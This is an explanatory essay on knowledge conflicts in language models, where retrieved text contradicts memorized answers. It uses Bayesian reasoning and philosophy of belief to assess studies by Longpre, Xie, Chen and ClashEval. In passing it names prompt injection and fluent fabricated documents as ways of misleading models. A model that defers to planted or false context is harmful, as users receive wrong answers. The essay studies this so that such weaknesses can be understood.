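# When documents contradict what a language model has memorized: a test of responsiveness to reasons for belief

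## What it would mean for a model to respond to evidence

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and the trained model can reproduce many of the facts in that writing. A typical model, when asked who directed the 1949 film *The Third Man*, will correctly answer Carol Reed. But if the question follows a sentence copied from a web page that credits the film to Orson Welles, who acted in it, the model can answer either Reed or Welles. Researchers call such a case a knowledge conflict, and they have published many experiments on which answer models give and what influences the choice.

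Much of that literature counts how often models side with the sentence, but the count alone can't show whether siding with it was sensible. A careful person who read the same sentence would ask where it came from, how sure they already were about Reed, and whether people who get this film wrong tend to get it wrong in this way. That person would be using theoretical reason-responsiveness, the capacity to form, keep and revise beliefs according to the reasons for and against their truth. (Practical reason-responsiveness, by contrast, concerns what to do.) Whether language models have this theoretical capacity, or something that behaves like it, depends on how their answers vary when the evidence varies.

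### Memory, context and the kinds of conflict

A model's memorized answer is the one it gives from its weights alone, which are the numbers adjusted in training. Researchers usually call the knowledge behind such answers "parametric knowledge" or the model's "prior". The context is the text that a user or a piece of software gives the model when it answers, such as a pasted article, a search result or the user's own claim. Some of this text comes from retrieval, in which software fetches documents from a collection or the web and adds them to the context. Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so the memorized answer remains in the model when a new document is added. For this reason, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) regard conflict between the two as inevitable under retrieval in their survey, *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*.

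The survey sorts conflicts by which sources disagree. The model has memorized that Reed directed *The Third Man*, but the web page credits Welles, so this is a context-memory conflict. If the software had fetched two pages, one crediting Reed and the other Welles, there would be an inter-context conflict between them, regardless of what the model had memorized. A model has an intra-memory conflict if, without any document, it answers Reed when asked who directed the film but Welles when asked whose film it is. Xu and colleagues trace intra-memory conflicts largely to inconsistencies in the training text.

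The word "memory" can be misleading here because developers also use it for facts about a user that some AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools) store and load into later sessions. In the survey's terms, these facts are context. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) accordingly classifies a conflict between an agent's stored memory and its written procedures, or "skills", as inter-context conflict.

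According to the survey, researchers have studied context-memory conflict more than the other kinds. It also bears most directly on belief revision, since it sets new information against something the model already had. Inconsistent memory still matters, though. If a model's answer changes with the phrasing of the question, there is no single memorized answer for a document to contradict, and it ought to take less evidence to change the model's answer. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) cites work with a dataset called DynamicQA in which models showed more uncertainty about disputable facts than about canonical ones, which is at least consistent with that expectation. A conflict also exists only relative to a particular model. If a model has stored nothing about a film, a page about that film can't contradict its memory. Xu and colleagues warn that experimenters have to select questions that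 match what the tested model has stored.

A model should follow the context sometimes, but not always. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give a football example. Argentina's men were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before that match has memorized an outdated answer, which it should change when it reads a sentence reporting the result. But a model that readily defers to the context is also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material that the model will process. Xu and colleagues name outdated weights and polluted documents as the two main causes of context-memory conflict. The two can look the same in the text, since either can appear as a single sentence that contradicts what the model would otherwise have answered.

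### Reasons for belief

Some considerations that might get a model to write "Welles" have nothing to do with who directed the film. The company running the model may have instructed it to answer only from the page supplied. The user may be getting annoyed. These could be perfectly good reasons for giving an answer, but they are no reason to think it true. The philosopher Conor McHugh, in *Attitudinal Control*, makes the difference vivid with bribes. Offered a fortune to believe that it rained on Aristotle's thirtieth birthday, you might badly want to believe it and try hard, and you would fail. The money gives you a motive and tells you nothing about the weather. (Offered the same fortune merely to *say* that it rained, you would have no trouble at all.)

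The vocabulary for describing responsiveness to reasons comes from work on action. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza (2012, first published 1998) hold that a person controls an action only if the process that produces it is the person's own and responds to reasons. They divide this responsiveness into receptivity, the capacity to recognize reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on the reasons one recognizes. McHugh's examples show that either can fail without the other. A compulsive hand-washer may lack reactivity, seeing strong reason to stop but being unable to. An insane agent may act smoothly on whatever they take their reasons to be, but lack receptivity because they have no comprehensible view of what reasons there are.

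Fischer and Ravizza define both capacities by what would happen in other circumstances, and McHugh follows them. An agent is receptive if their view of their reasons would change in an understandable way as the situation changed, and reactive if their conduct would change to match. The same process must operate in both the actual and the altered situation. If a neural implant would take over in the altered situation, we learn nothing from that situation about the process operating in the actual one.

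McHugh then applies the account to belief. He argues that a person is responsible for a belief only if a mechanism of their own, such as perception, memory or reasoning, formed or sustains it. That mechanism must also be both receptive and reactive to epistemic reasons, meaning reasons that bear on truth. His example of lost receptivity is paranoid delusion, in which the person explains away all counterevidence or even reads it as support. Reactivity is lost in what he calls alienated beliefs, such as a prejudice that someone still holds despite sincerely disavowing it and judging it to be unsupported.

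Both failures have counterparts in a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It might treat an encyclopedia and an anonymous comment as equally good authority for Welles, or it might write that the comment looks unreliable and then answer Welles anyway. A single answer won't reveal either fault. On McHugh's account, a believer need not be responding to any genuine reason on a given occasion, and even a belief that comes from wishful thinking can qualify, so long as there are circumstances in which the person would have refrained from it. Because responsiveness depends on a range of cases, an experimenter has to ask the same question again with a different source and see whether the answer changes.

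McHugh's larger aim is to explain when people must answer for their beliefs, but *The Reasons-Responsiveness Account of Doxastic Responsibility and the Basing Relation* argues that a belief can respond to reasons in his sense without the believer being responsible for it. Philosophers also dispute the requirement that the mechanism be the believer's own. In *Doxastic Responsibility, Guidance Control, and Ownership of Belief*, Osborne criticizes Miriam McCormick's version, which says that ownership requires a history of coming to see oneself as answerable. Osborne imagines a being that forms in a swamp and immediately tells onlookers that humans are his inferiors and should serve him. It seems fair to demand his reasons even though he has no history, but Osborne admits that intuitions about so strange a case may be shaky. A language model would raise the same difficulty, since it has had no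 upbringing either. These objections don't undermine the experiments, which need only the notion of responsiveness and don't measure responsibility.

### Whether a belief has to respond to evidence

If a model's answers did not change with the evidence at all, we could conclude either that it has stubborn beliefs or that it has no beliefs on the matter, only outputs. Which conclusion is right depends on how responsive to evidence a state must be to count as a belief.

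Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, argues that a mental state isn't a belief if a person has strong evidence against it, evidence that nothing else defeats, and couldn't revise it with the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have. It may instead be a supposition or a pretense. One of her examples of revision is a human knowledge conflict: someone thinks Missoula is the capital of Montana, a friend from Montana tells them it is Helena, and they change their mind. She reasons that people are rationally required to revise a belief when they have strong evidence against it, and are never rationally required to do what they can't, so anyone who has a belief must be able to revise it.

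This is weaker than it sounds. Helton asks for an ability, which a person may rarely use, and she counts lowering one's confidence as revising. She also leaves out how people form beliefs in the first place, because some psychological evidence suggests that people believe by default whatever they entertain. A parallel argument about formation could then leave humans with no beliefs at all, and she takes that as proof that the parallel argument has a false premise. (The allowance is a generous one for language models, too. A model that took in every claim on first contact could still pass, provided that later evidence could dislodge what it took in.)

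Carolina Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, also holds that belief requires a capacity to respond rationally to evidence, but she starts from what people use the word "belief" for. People call an attitude a belief to tell others that offering evidence is a way to change it, and that would be false if the attitude lacked the capacity. Distraction, social pressure or a wish to go on believing can mask the capacity, though, and Flores argues that this happens in clinical delusions. Patients put effort into avoiding counterevidence, which would be pointless if it could not affect them, and in successful cognitive behavioral therapy they respond to it and give the delusion up. She therefore counts delusions as beliefs, whereas McHugh sees in paranoid delusion an incapacity to recognize reasons.

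She disagrees with Helton about obligation. In her view, many animals have beliefs, and it would be odd to tell a bee that it *ought* to revise one. She claims only that anyone can assess a belief for how well it adjusts to evidence. Bees can adjust to evidence, since they seem to update their map of the surroundings when another bee's dance indicates where the pollen is. Caterpillars can't. They find food by climbing toward the light, and if an experimenter puts a lamp at the foot of the tree, they climb down and starve. A model that repeated whatever name appeared in its context would resemble the caterpillar. It would answer correctly whenever the documents were right, but without weighing them as evidence.

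The idea that a capacity can be masked makes Flores's view easier to reconcile with inconsistent behavior, but harder to test. When an irrelevant phrase disrupts a model's answer, the phrase may be masking a capacity the model still has, or the model may never have had it. To find out, researchers can remove the phrase and check whether evidence then changes the answer in an orderly way. If a reasonable search finds no conditions in which it does, appealing to a mask doesn't help explain the model's behavior.

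It is unclear whether standards of rationality apply to language models at all, a doubt that hardly arises with people. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish irrational things, which fall short of standards that apply to them, from arational things, such as toasters, to which no such standards apply. They argue that some language models are subject to norms of rational belief and others aren't, depending partly on whether training has made truth a goal of the model's internal states. The question matters especially when a model follows a document because it was instructed to, since people too can accept a claim as a premise for some purpose without believing it. Experiments can proceed without settling this question. Researchers can work out what pattern of answers rational belief revision would produce and check whether a model's answers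 fit. A misfit counts against reason-responsiveness whether the model is irrational or arational.

### How far the answer should move

The standard account of that pattern works with credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, and with Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that fixes how evidence should change them. (Flores suggests that people update in roughly this way when motives and emotions don't interfere.) The rule is easiest to use in terms of odds. Let A and B be rival answers and let D be the fact that a document names B. Then

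P(B | D) / P(A | D) = [P(B) / P(A)] × [P(D | B) / P(D | A)]

The left side is the odds of B against A after taking the document into account. The first bracket is the odds before the document. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if B is true than if A is true. A ratio of 100 multiplies the odds by 100, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

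Let A be Reed and B be Welles. Suppose a model is less sure than most about who directed the film, with credence 0.90 in Reed and 0.01 in each of ten other directors, including Welles. It then reads a document that credits Welles. How much credence it should now give Welles depends on where the document comes from, which we have not yet specified.

Suppose it comes from a film database that is right 95 percent of the time, whichever answer is true, and whose clerical errors are spread evenly over the ten false names. If Welles directed the film, the database names him with probability 0.95. If someone else did, it names Welles only by mistake, with probability 0.05 / 10 = 0.005. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.005 = 190. The odds of Welles against everybody else therefore rise from 1 to 99 to 190 to 99, a credence of about 0.66.

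Two other sources make a useful comparison. A trivia page is right only 60 percent of the time, with its errors again spread evenly. A fan site is right 95 percent of the time, like the database, but when it is wrong about this film, it always credits the film's famous actor.

| Source | Chance it names Welles if he directed | Chance it names Welles if someone else did | Likelihood ratio | Credence in Welles afterwards | Credence in Reed afterwards |
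|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: 95% right, errors spread evenly | 0.95 | 0.005 | 190 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Trivia page: 60% right, errors spread evenly | 0.60 | 0.04 | 15 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Fan site: 95% right, every error lands on Welles | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.16 | 0.76 |

The database is right 95 percent of the time, so it should leave someone 95 percent sure of the name it gives if they began with all eleven names equally likely. The model here gave Welles a probability of only 0.01 before reading the document, so the document should leave it less than 95 percent sure of Welles.

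When the fan site names Welles, that is weak evidence, about as weak as the trivia page's, even though the site is 95 percent accurate, the same as the database. The database rarely names Welles by mistake, but whenever the fan site is wrong about this film, it names him. Someone who knew only the accuracy figure would treat the two sources alike.

A common piece of advice is to trust whichever is more reliable, the memory or the source. This follows from Bayes' rule if the source's errors and the model's doubts are both spread evenly over the alternatives. Welles then becomes more probable than Reed once the source's accuracy exceeds the model's credence in Reed, which is 90 percent here. The advice fails for the fan site. Its 95 percent accuracy makes it more reliable than the memory, but Reed should still be much more probable than Welles.

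Experimenters often report the context-following rate, the share of conflicts in which the model gives the context's answer. In a hundred conflicts exactly like this one, a model that always gave its most probable answer should follow the database every time and never follow the trivia page or the fan site. A model that drew its answers at random in proportion to its credences should follow the database about 66 times, the trivia page about 13 and the fan site about 16. So a context-following rate cannot be judged rational or irrational without knowing how reliable the source is and how its errors are distributed.

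The difference between a wrong answer and an unreasonable one matters for interpreting the experiments, because many of them use counterfactual documents, which the experimenters have altered or written to state something false. A model that follows one gives a wrong answer, but the answer may still be reasonable, since a reader who saw no sign of tampering might be justified in believing the document.

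### Four tests

Experimenters seldom know what likelihood ratio to assign to a document. They also can't observe a model's credence directly, so they often use token probability, the probability that the model assigns to the next piece of text, as a proxy. A model that treated every document as nearly infallible could follow all of them and still obey Bayes' rule, given its own assumptions about their reliability. But the rule also governs how answers should differ between two situations, and experimenters can test this by knowing only the direction of the difference. Four such comparisons make usable tests.

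Better evidence should move the answer more. If the memory stays fixed and two sources err in the same pattern, the model should side with a source that is right 95 percent of the time more often than with one that is right 60 percent of the time. The model should also consider what it can tell about the source. Suppose the context includes a note that a site habitually names a film's star as its director. The note is undercutting evidence because it weakens the site's support for Welles without showing that he didn't direct the film. If the model had switched its answer from Reed to Welles because of the site, the note should move it back toward Reed.

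A document should change a well-supported memory less. With the same database, if Reed starts at a lower credence of 0.50 and each rival at 0.05, the same document raises Welles to about 0.91. If Reed starts at 0.99 and each rival at 0.001, Welles reaches only about 0.16. But a model might be confident without good support, for example because its training text repeated a popular error thousands of times, and its resistance to correction would then be no virtue. Experimenters can usually measure confidence but have to guess at the support behind it, so they should interpret a pass on this test with some caution.

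A feature with a likelihood ratio of 1 should not change a model's answer, and neither should rewording the question without changing its meaning. Deciding which features are irrelevant takes some care, since polished prose may be weak evidence of a careful source. Repetition is even harder to judge, because its weight depends on whether the sources are independent. If a second database that makes its errors independently also credits Welles, credence in Welles should rise from 0.66 to above 0.99. If the second database merely copied the first, credence should stay at 0.66. A model that counts pages without considering where they got their information will get one of these cases wrong.

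When a model changes a belief, it should also change the beliefs that depend on it. Welles was American and Reed was English, so a model that now accepts Welles as the director should also change its answer about the director's nationality and drop the film from a list of Reed's work. The same applies to credences. A model that assigns 0.66 to Welles being the director can't coherently assign less than 0.66 to the director being American. Logical theories of belief revision go further and give rules for which beliefs to keep and which to give up. This comparison catches a failure that the others can miss. A program could learn to copy names from reputable pages, ignore disreputable ones, and resist correction longer where its memory was strong, yet still tell the next user that Orson Welles, the director of *The Third Man*, was English.

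## Swapped names and fluent false documents

Two studies, from 2021 and 2023, shaped much of the later work on knowledge conflict. In both, researchers gave models documents that contradicted their memorized answers. The models in the first study often ignored the document, while those in the second almost always followed it. The two studies used different models and also made the documents differently. If the change in documents explains the different results, the models may have been responding to the quality of the documents.

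### Replacing the answer in a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions paired with passages and replaced the answer throughout each passage. One question was whom the United States fought in the First World War. The original passage describes the United States declaring war on Germany in April 1917, and the altered version replaces Germany with Taiwan. Given the altered passage, their model still answered Germany.

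They used four kinds of replacement. The main one, corpus substitution, replaced the answer with a random answer of the same type from the same dataset, so a passage might say that Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter. A type swap used an answer of a different type, such as the United Nations. A popularity substitution used a person of a chosen level of fame from Wikidata, a public database of facts. An alias substitution used another name for the same person, such as Simon Peter, so it created no real conflict.

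The researchers mainly tested T5, a text-generating model, in sizes from 60 million to 11 billion weights. They fine-tuned it (trained it further for this task) on a question collection called Natural Questions, pairing each question with the passage that a retrieval program had ranked highest. For the test, they skipped retrieval and supplied either a passage known to contain the answer or its altered copy. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage.

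The study's main measure is the memorization ratio, the number of original answers divided by the number of original and substituted answers together. It was 29.5 percent on questions from the training set and 27.1 percent on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, but only 1.5 percent on new questions whose answers had not. So the model kept giving the original answer mainly when that answer had appeared in fine-tuning. The ratio leaves out answers that were neither the original nor the substitute, which were common. When all answers are counted, the model gave the original up to 20 percent of the time and the substitute rarely more than half the time. A version trained on news questions relied much more on memorized answers, giving the original up to 75 percent of the time.

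On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15 percent in the smallest T5 to at least 50 percent in the largest. It also rose when the passages used in training were poorer. This makes some sense, since a model trained on passages that often lack the answer will do better if it learns to fall back on memory.

Longpre and colleagues regarded most reliance on memory as a fault, and they nearly eliminated it by adding altered passages to the training set. The ratio on training questions fell from 29.5 to 2.6 percent, and accuracy on ordinary questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9 to 40.0 percent. But training a model to accept Taiwan as readily as Germany teaches it that the passage is always right, rather than how to weigh evidence.

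### Writing a passage for the other answer

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapped names were unconvincing. In one of their examples, a swap produces a sentence saying that London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. Given this sentence, ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C.

They therefore had ChatGPT write the opposing passage from scratch. They first asked each of eight models a question without any document and had it write supporting background, which they treated as the model's memory. They then chose a different answer and told ChatGPT to write evidence for it, allowing invented content as long as it was realistic. In one resulting passage, Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a royal palace and a listing on the French government's website.

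The researchers then used a separate language program to check whether each passage supported its answer. The program was right on 99 percent of the 200 examples they inspected by hand. They also showed each model its own background passage and discarded the question if the model changed its answer. On PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about people, places and works, the share of answers that changed ranged from 2.3 percent for Llama2-70B to 16.6 percent for Vicuna-33B. The models then chose among the memorized answer, the opposing answer and "uncertain".

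When given a single passage as evidence, the models, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2, often kept the memorized answer if the passage had a swapped name, but almost always followed the passage if it was written from scratch. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, passages from this collection and two others. Most answers followed the passage, except on one set of overtly counterfactual texts.

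Xie and colleagues concluded that false documents can easily deceive models, but the rates at which models followed these documents overstate the danger. The study kept questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory, and for those questions on PopQA, the opposing passage supported the true answer. For example, one model answered from memory that Martin Ransohoff produced the 1963 film *The Cardinal*, and the opposing passage correctly credited Otto Preminger. Before the checks, GPT-4's memorized answers were wrong on 48.7 percent of PopQA questions, so a good part of its "receptiveness" may have come from correcting errors. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by using only questions that all their models answered correctly without a document.

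The second check also has a weakness. Xie and colleagues took the surviving answers to be firm beliefs, but a model that repeated whatever its context supported would pass the check perfectly, and they were trying to measure that tendency.

### Clues of tampering

Xie and colleagues attributed the contradiction to coherence, because a name swap leaves traces of the original answer and a passage written from scratch does not. Jeripity Venkata (2026) adopts this explanation in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, and writes that models kept 47 percent of their answers under name swaps but followed 96 percent of fluently written documents. The 47 percent seems to be a mistake, since Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, restate Longpre's result as 17 percent original answers and 47 percent *substituted* ones. A gap still needs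 explaining, but it is smaller than Jeripity Venkata describes.

The explanation is reasonable as far as it goes. The London sentence contains evidence for both answers, since the name points to London and the monument points to Washington. If London really were the American capital, a text placing the Washington Monument there would be very unlikely, so a reader who keeps the original answer is weighing the whole passage. Grammar isn't the problem. Human graders in Longpre's study judged the new name a grammatical fit in 84 percent of corpus substitutions, against 98 percent for the unaltered passages. The trouble is that the passage conflicts with other things the reader knows, and one would expect larger models to notice this more often. In Xie's tests, Llama2-70B and Vicuna-33B did keep the memorized answer under name swaps more often than their smaller siblings. (They also have better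 memories, which would have the same effect.)

The comparison within Xie's study supports the explanation well, because the models stayed the same while the documents changed. Longpre's results fit it much less well. Although he and his colleagues used the same kind of swap throughout, the memorization ratio ranged from 29.5 percent to 1.5 percent depending on whether the answer had appeared in the model's training data.

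Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence against it. They made similar swaps but used Fusion-in-Decoder, a T5-based model that can read a hundred retrieved passages at once. When they replaced the answer in all hundred, the memorization ratio was only 3.6 percent. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the volume of evidence, but when Chen and colleagues gave a model trained on a hundred passages just one at test time, the ratio was even lower, at 1.5 percent. A model both trained and tested on single passages had a ratio of 14.1 percent. The difference came from how often the training passages included the answer, which was nearly 90 percent of the time with a hundred passages and about half the time with one. These models had learned how much to rely on passages in general, and they relied on clumsy forgeries in the same way.

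In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the correct name in place but negated the verb, so that a football team "did not win" its division in the year in question. When every sentence containing the answer was negated, the hundred-passage model still gave that answer 71 percent of the time. It was picking out a suitable name largely regardless of what the sentence said about it.

So there are probably two separate explanations. The chat models of 2023 seemed to react to signs of tampering. Longpre's models kept to their memorized answers more because of how they were trained. It is hard to believe they detected incoherence when a closely related model missed the word "not".

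The reason a fluent passage is so effective is less clear. Fouilhé and colleagues found that a passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) elaborating a falsehood raised the average probability of the false answer more than a bare sentence stating it did. This held for all 31 of their models, with a median difference of 19 percentage points. But elaboration can't be essential, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a bare false sentence at least 98 percent of the time in Jeripity Venkata's tests. A bare sentence offers no supporting detail, but it also contains no leftover details, such as a monument, that would reveal the falsehood.

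### What coherence is worth

A model that responds to coherence is responding to evidence only if coherent documents are more likely to be true than incoherent ones. How much more likely they are depends on what false documents usually look like.

Suppose 95 percent of true documents are coherent, but only 30 percent of false ones are coherent, because most come from careless people or crude editing. Coherence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3, in favor of truth, and incoherence has a ratio of 0.05 / 0.70, or 1 to 14. If cheap writing software raises the coherent share of false documents to 80 percent, the ratio for coherence drops to about 1.2, which makes it almost worthless as evidence. Incoherence still has a ratio of 0.05 / 0.20, or 1 to 4. These percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

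In the second situation, a sensible reader would still distrust the London sentence but would hardly trust the Néma passage more for being polished. Xie's experiment deliberately creates that situation, because ChatGPT was instructed to make the false passages realistic. The tested models had no access to this information. People had written most of their training text, in which polish may well have been a better sign of care than it is now.

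A fluent passage could still deserve belief if it came from a reliable source, but Xie and colleagues didn't name one, so the models had only the content to go on. Sometimes that was enough for them to resist. Most of the 50 cases the researchers inspected in which a model kept its memorized answer involved an ambiguous passage, a question that gave away its own answer, or a piece of common sense, as with a passage arguing that snow is black.

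### When one passage agrees with memory

In the second half of their study, Xie and colleagues presented supporting and opposing passages together, in random order. For the supporting passage, they used the background the model itself had written. For larger mixtures, they added human-written passages (from Wikipedia, for PopQA) and more generated ones. The following percentages show how often four of the models kept the memorized answer on PopQA, excluding "uncertain" answers.

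| Passages for and against the memorized answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | PaLM2 | Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for, 2 against | 3.7 | 8.9 | 15.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 for, 2 against | 30.0 | 50.3 | 15.8 | 34.6 |
| 1 for, 1 against | 43.0 | 65.4 | 56.8 | 58.4 |
| 2 for, 2 against | 63.3 | 75.4 | 53.9 | 65.1 |
| 2 for, 1 against | 86.2 | 91.0 | 69.9 | 83.7 |
| 2 for, 0 against | 99.8 | 99.8 | 89.5 | 91.7 |

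A single supporting passage raised the share of memorized answers from near zero to around half. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the human tendency to favor information that fits what one already thinks.

Bayes' rule suggests a milder verdict. The model in the earlier example gives Reed a credence of 0.90 and Welles 0.01 as director of *The Third Man*. A database entry for Welles multiplies the odds of Welles against Reed by 190. An entry for Reed in an equally good and independent database divides them by 190, which returns the odds to 90 to 1 for Reed, so the model should answer Reed every time. Siding with the passage that agrees with memory follows from having a prior. If the memorized answers were as firm as Xie and colleagues believed, the models should have sided with memory more often than 43 or 65 percent of the time.

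A model would be biased if it gave a passage extra weight *because* the passage agreed with its memorized answer. The case of two opposing passages against one supporting passage gives some evidence of this bias. If all three are independent and equally good, one opposing passage cancels the supporting one, leaving a single opposing passage, which these models almost always followed. Yet GPT-4 kept its memorized answer half the time. There are good reasons to hesitate in this case, though. The two opposing passages might share an origin, in which case the second adds little. The disagreement also shows that at least one source is wrong, which is a reason to trust all of them a little less. Because the passages came without sources, the experiment can't distinguish bias from caution.

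Detail also affected ChatGPT's answers more in the opposing passage than in the supporting one. When the researchers cut the opposing passage down to its bare answer, the share of opposing answers fell from 56.7 to 18.8 percent. When they did the same to the supporting passage, the share of memorized answers barely changed, from 42.7 to 43.9 percent. Xie and colleagues see this as further evidence of bias, but note that the supporting details were already in ChatGPT's memory. A person learns little from hearing familiar reasons again but needs reasons to accept an unfamiliar claim.

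GPT-4's results by popularity are also what one would hope for. It kept the memorized answer about 80 percent of the time on questions about the most popular subjects, which its training text presumably covered most often.

The effects of order are much harder to defend. The order of the passages is not evidence about who produced a film, so it should have a likelihood ratio of 1. With one passage on each side, Llama2-7B kept the memorized answer 33.3 percent of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8 percent when it came second. PaLM2's rate rose from 38.6 to 72.2 percent, while GPT-4 was nearly unaffected, with a change of less than two points. Layout also mattered on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning. ChatGPT switched to the opposite answer in 38.2 percent of cases when the researchers split the evidence it had relied on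 into separate facts and left the rival passage whole.

### When repetition counts

The table also shows models moving toward whichever answer had more passages behind it. Whether they should depends on how much each new document adds to the ones before it. If D₁ and D₂ are two documents that both name B, the likelihood ratio of the second, once the first is known, is

P(D₂ | B, D₁) / P(D₂ | not B, D₁)

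This ratio is 190 if the second database is independent and 1 if it is a copy. If it copies half its entries from the first and researches the rest itself, the ratio is 0.975 / 0.5025, or about 1.9, and credence in Welles rises only from 0.66 to 0.79. Even if it copies only one entry in ten, the ratio is about 9. A small chance of copying removes most of the value of agreement, because when two documents share an error, copying is a much more likely explanation than coincidence.

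Retrieved passages are rarely independent. Chen and colleagues took theirs from Wikipedia in 100-word segments, so several could come from one article. For each question in Natural Questions, an average of 16.7 of the 100 passages mentioned the correct answer. When the researchers replaced that answer in a random half of those passages, the model still gave the original 52 percent of the time and the substitute 25 percent. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, the figures were 59 and 15 percent. The researchers infer that the model used its memory to break ties, which would be a proper use of a prior. Clumsy swaps may also have contributed, since the model favored the original answer less when the alternative was more realistic.

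However, the model's answers depended more on a few passages than on how many passages supported each answer. Chen and colleagues next left the original answer intact only in the three passages to which the model paid most attention and replaced it everywhere else. The model gave the original answer 69 percent of the time and the substitute 12 percent, although most of the relevant passages now contained the substitute. Ignoring passages can be reasonable when they are near-duplicates, but this model had no apparent grounds for thinking that these were.

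The model's confidence was no better adjusted to the evidence. On Natural Questions, the probability it assigned to the correct answer fell in 48 percent of cases when the researchers altered a quarter of the relevant passages, and in 52 percent when they altered all of them. A rational reader's confidence in that answer should fall in nearly every case, and fall further as more passages contradict it.

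Fouilhé and colleagues tested repetition alone, without a second source, by writing a false sentence about a country's capital twice in a row and then asking for the capital. Every size of Pythia, a family of openly available models, favored the false capital in 85 to 97 percent of cases. Four or eight copies had little more effect than two. These models have not been trained to follow instructions and only continue text, so they may simply have been extending a pattern.

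## ClashEval: small and large errors against confident and unconfident answers

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) introduces a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, in which the document's error ranges from slight to absurd. For models whose token probabilities are available, it also measures how confident the model was in its memorized answer, using the probability of that answer before the model saw any document. Few of the experiments so far did either.

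ClashEval reports 1,294 questions, although its figures for the six domains add up to 1,278. The questions on drug doses draw on UpToDate, a reference site for clinicians, and those on numbers in the news draw on Associated Press stories from March 2024. The other four domains are Olympic records, years, personal names and cities, all from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote each question from a passage and picked out the correct answer.

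The researchers then changed that answer in the passage. They multiplied numbers by each of ten factors from 0.1 to 10, and shifted years by up to a century in either direction, in steps of 20 years. They gave names and cities a slight, a significant or a comical change. Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface, and Miami became Fort Lauderdale, Marisole or Miameme.

Each model answered every question without a document and then with one, under an instruction to use the retrieved context. The documents included the unaltered passages, so the benchmark also covers conflicts in which the document is right and the model's memory is wrong. If every document were false, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring them all. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3. Newer models have replaced all of them, so their scores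 are out of date, but the design is still the clearest test of whether the size of an error matters.

### One drug, five doses

One question is about the maximum daily dose of the antipsychotic olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The correct answer in the benchmark is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It switched to 30 when the document gave 30, and to 45 when the document gave 45. When the document gave 3, 12 or 300, GPT-4o stayed with 20.

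Rejecting 300 mg looks sensible, and accepting 45 could harm a patient. But GPT-4o wasn't simply measuring how far the document was from its own answer. Whether one subtracts or divides, 12 is closer to 20 than 45 is, yet GPT-4o rejected 12 and accepted 45. It may be that the question asks for a maximum. If doctors often prescribe 20 mg, the maximum can't be 12, but it could be 45. (With only one answer for each dose, it may also be chance.)

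The odds form of Bayes' rule shows what beliefs would make these answers reasonable. Suppose that GPT-4o begins with a credence of 0.60 in 20 mg and smaller credences in the other doses (these credences are invented). Suppose also that the document is as reliable as the film database described earlier, with a likelihood ratio of 190 for whichever dose it gives.

| Dose in the document | Credence in it before | Odds of it against 20 mg afterwards | Credence in it afterwards |
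|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mg | 0.15 | 47.5 to 1 | 0.97 |
| 45 mg | 0.02 | 6.3 to 1 | 0.79 |
| 12 mg | 0.001 | 0.32 to 1 | 0.16 |
| 300 mg | 0.00001 | 0.003 to 1 | 0.002 |

For 45 mg, the odds before reading are 0.02 to 0.60, or 1 to 30, and multiplying by 190 gives about 6.3 to 1. An agent with these credences that always gave its most probable answer would answer exactly as GPT-4o did for these four doses. Many other sets of credences would produce the same answers, as long as the credences for 30 and 45 mg start above about 0.003, which is 0.60 divided by 190, and those for the rejected doses start below it.

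The agent's confidence in its memorized answer also affects this calculation. If the agent starts at 0.95 for 20 mg and shrinks its other credences in proportion, 45 mg starts at 0.0025. The same document then brings the odds of 45 mg against 20 mg to 1 to 2, so the agent keeps its answer of 20 mg. A document giving 30 mg would still change its mind.

### How often the models took the wrong side

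The following percentages cover the questions on which exactly one of the two sources was right.

| Model | Took the document's false answer | Kept the correct memorized answer | Gave some other answer | Took the document's answer when only the document was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 10.2 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 16.3 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 12.2 | 86.0 |
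| Llama-3 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 26.3 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 6.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 13.7 | 84.1 |

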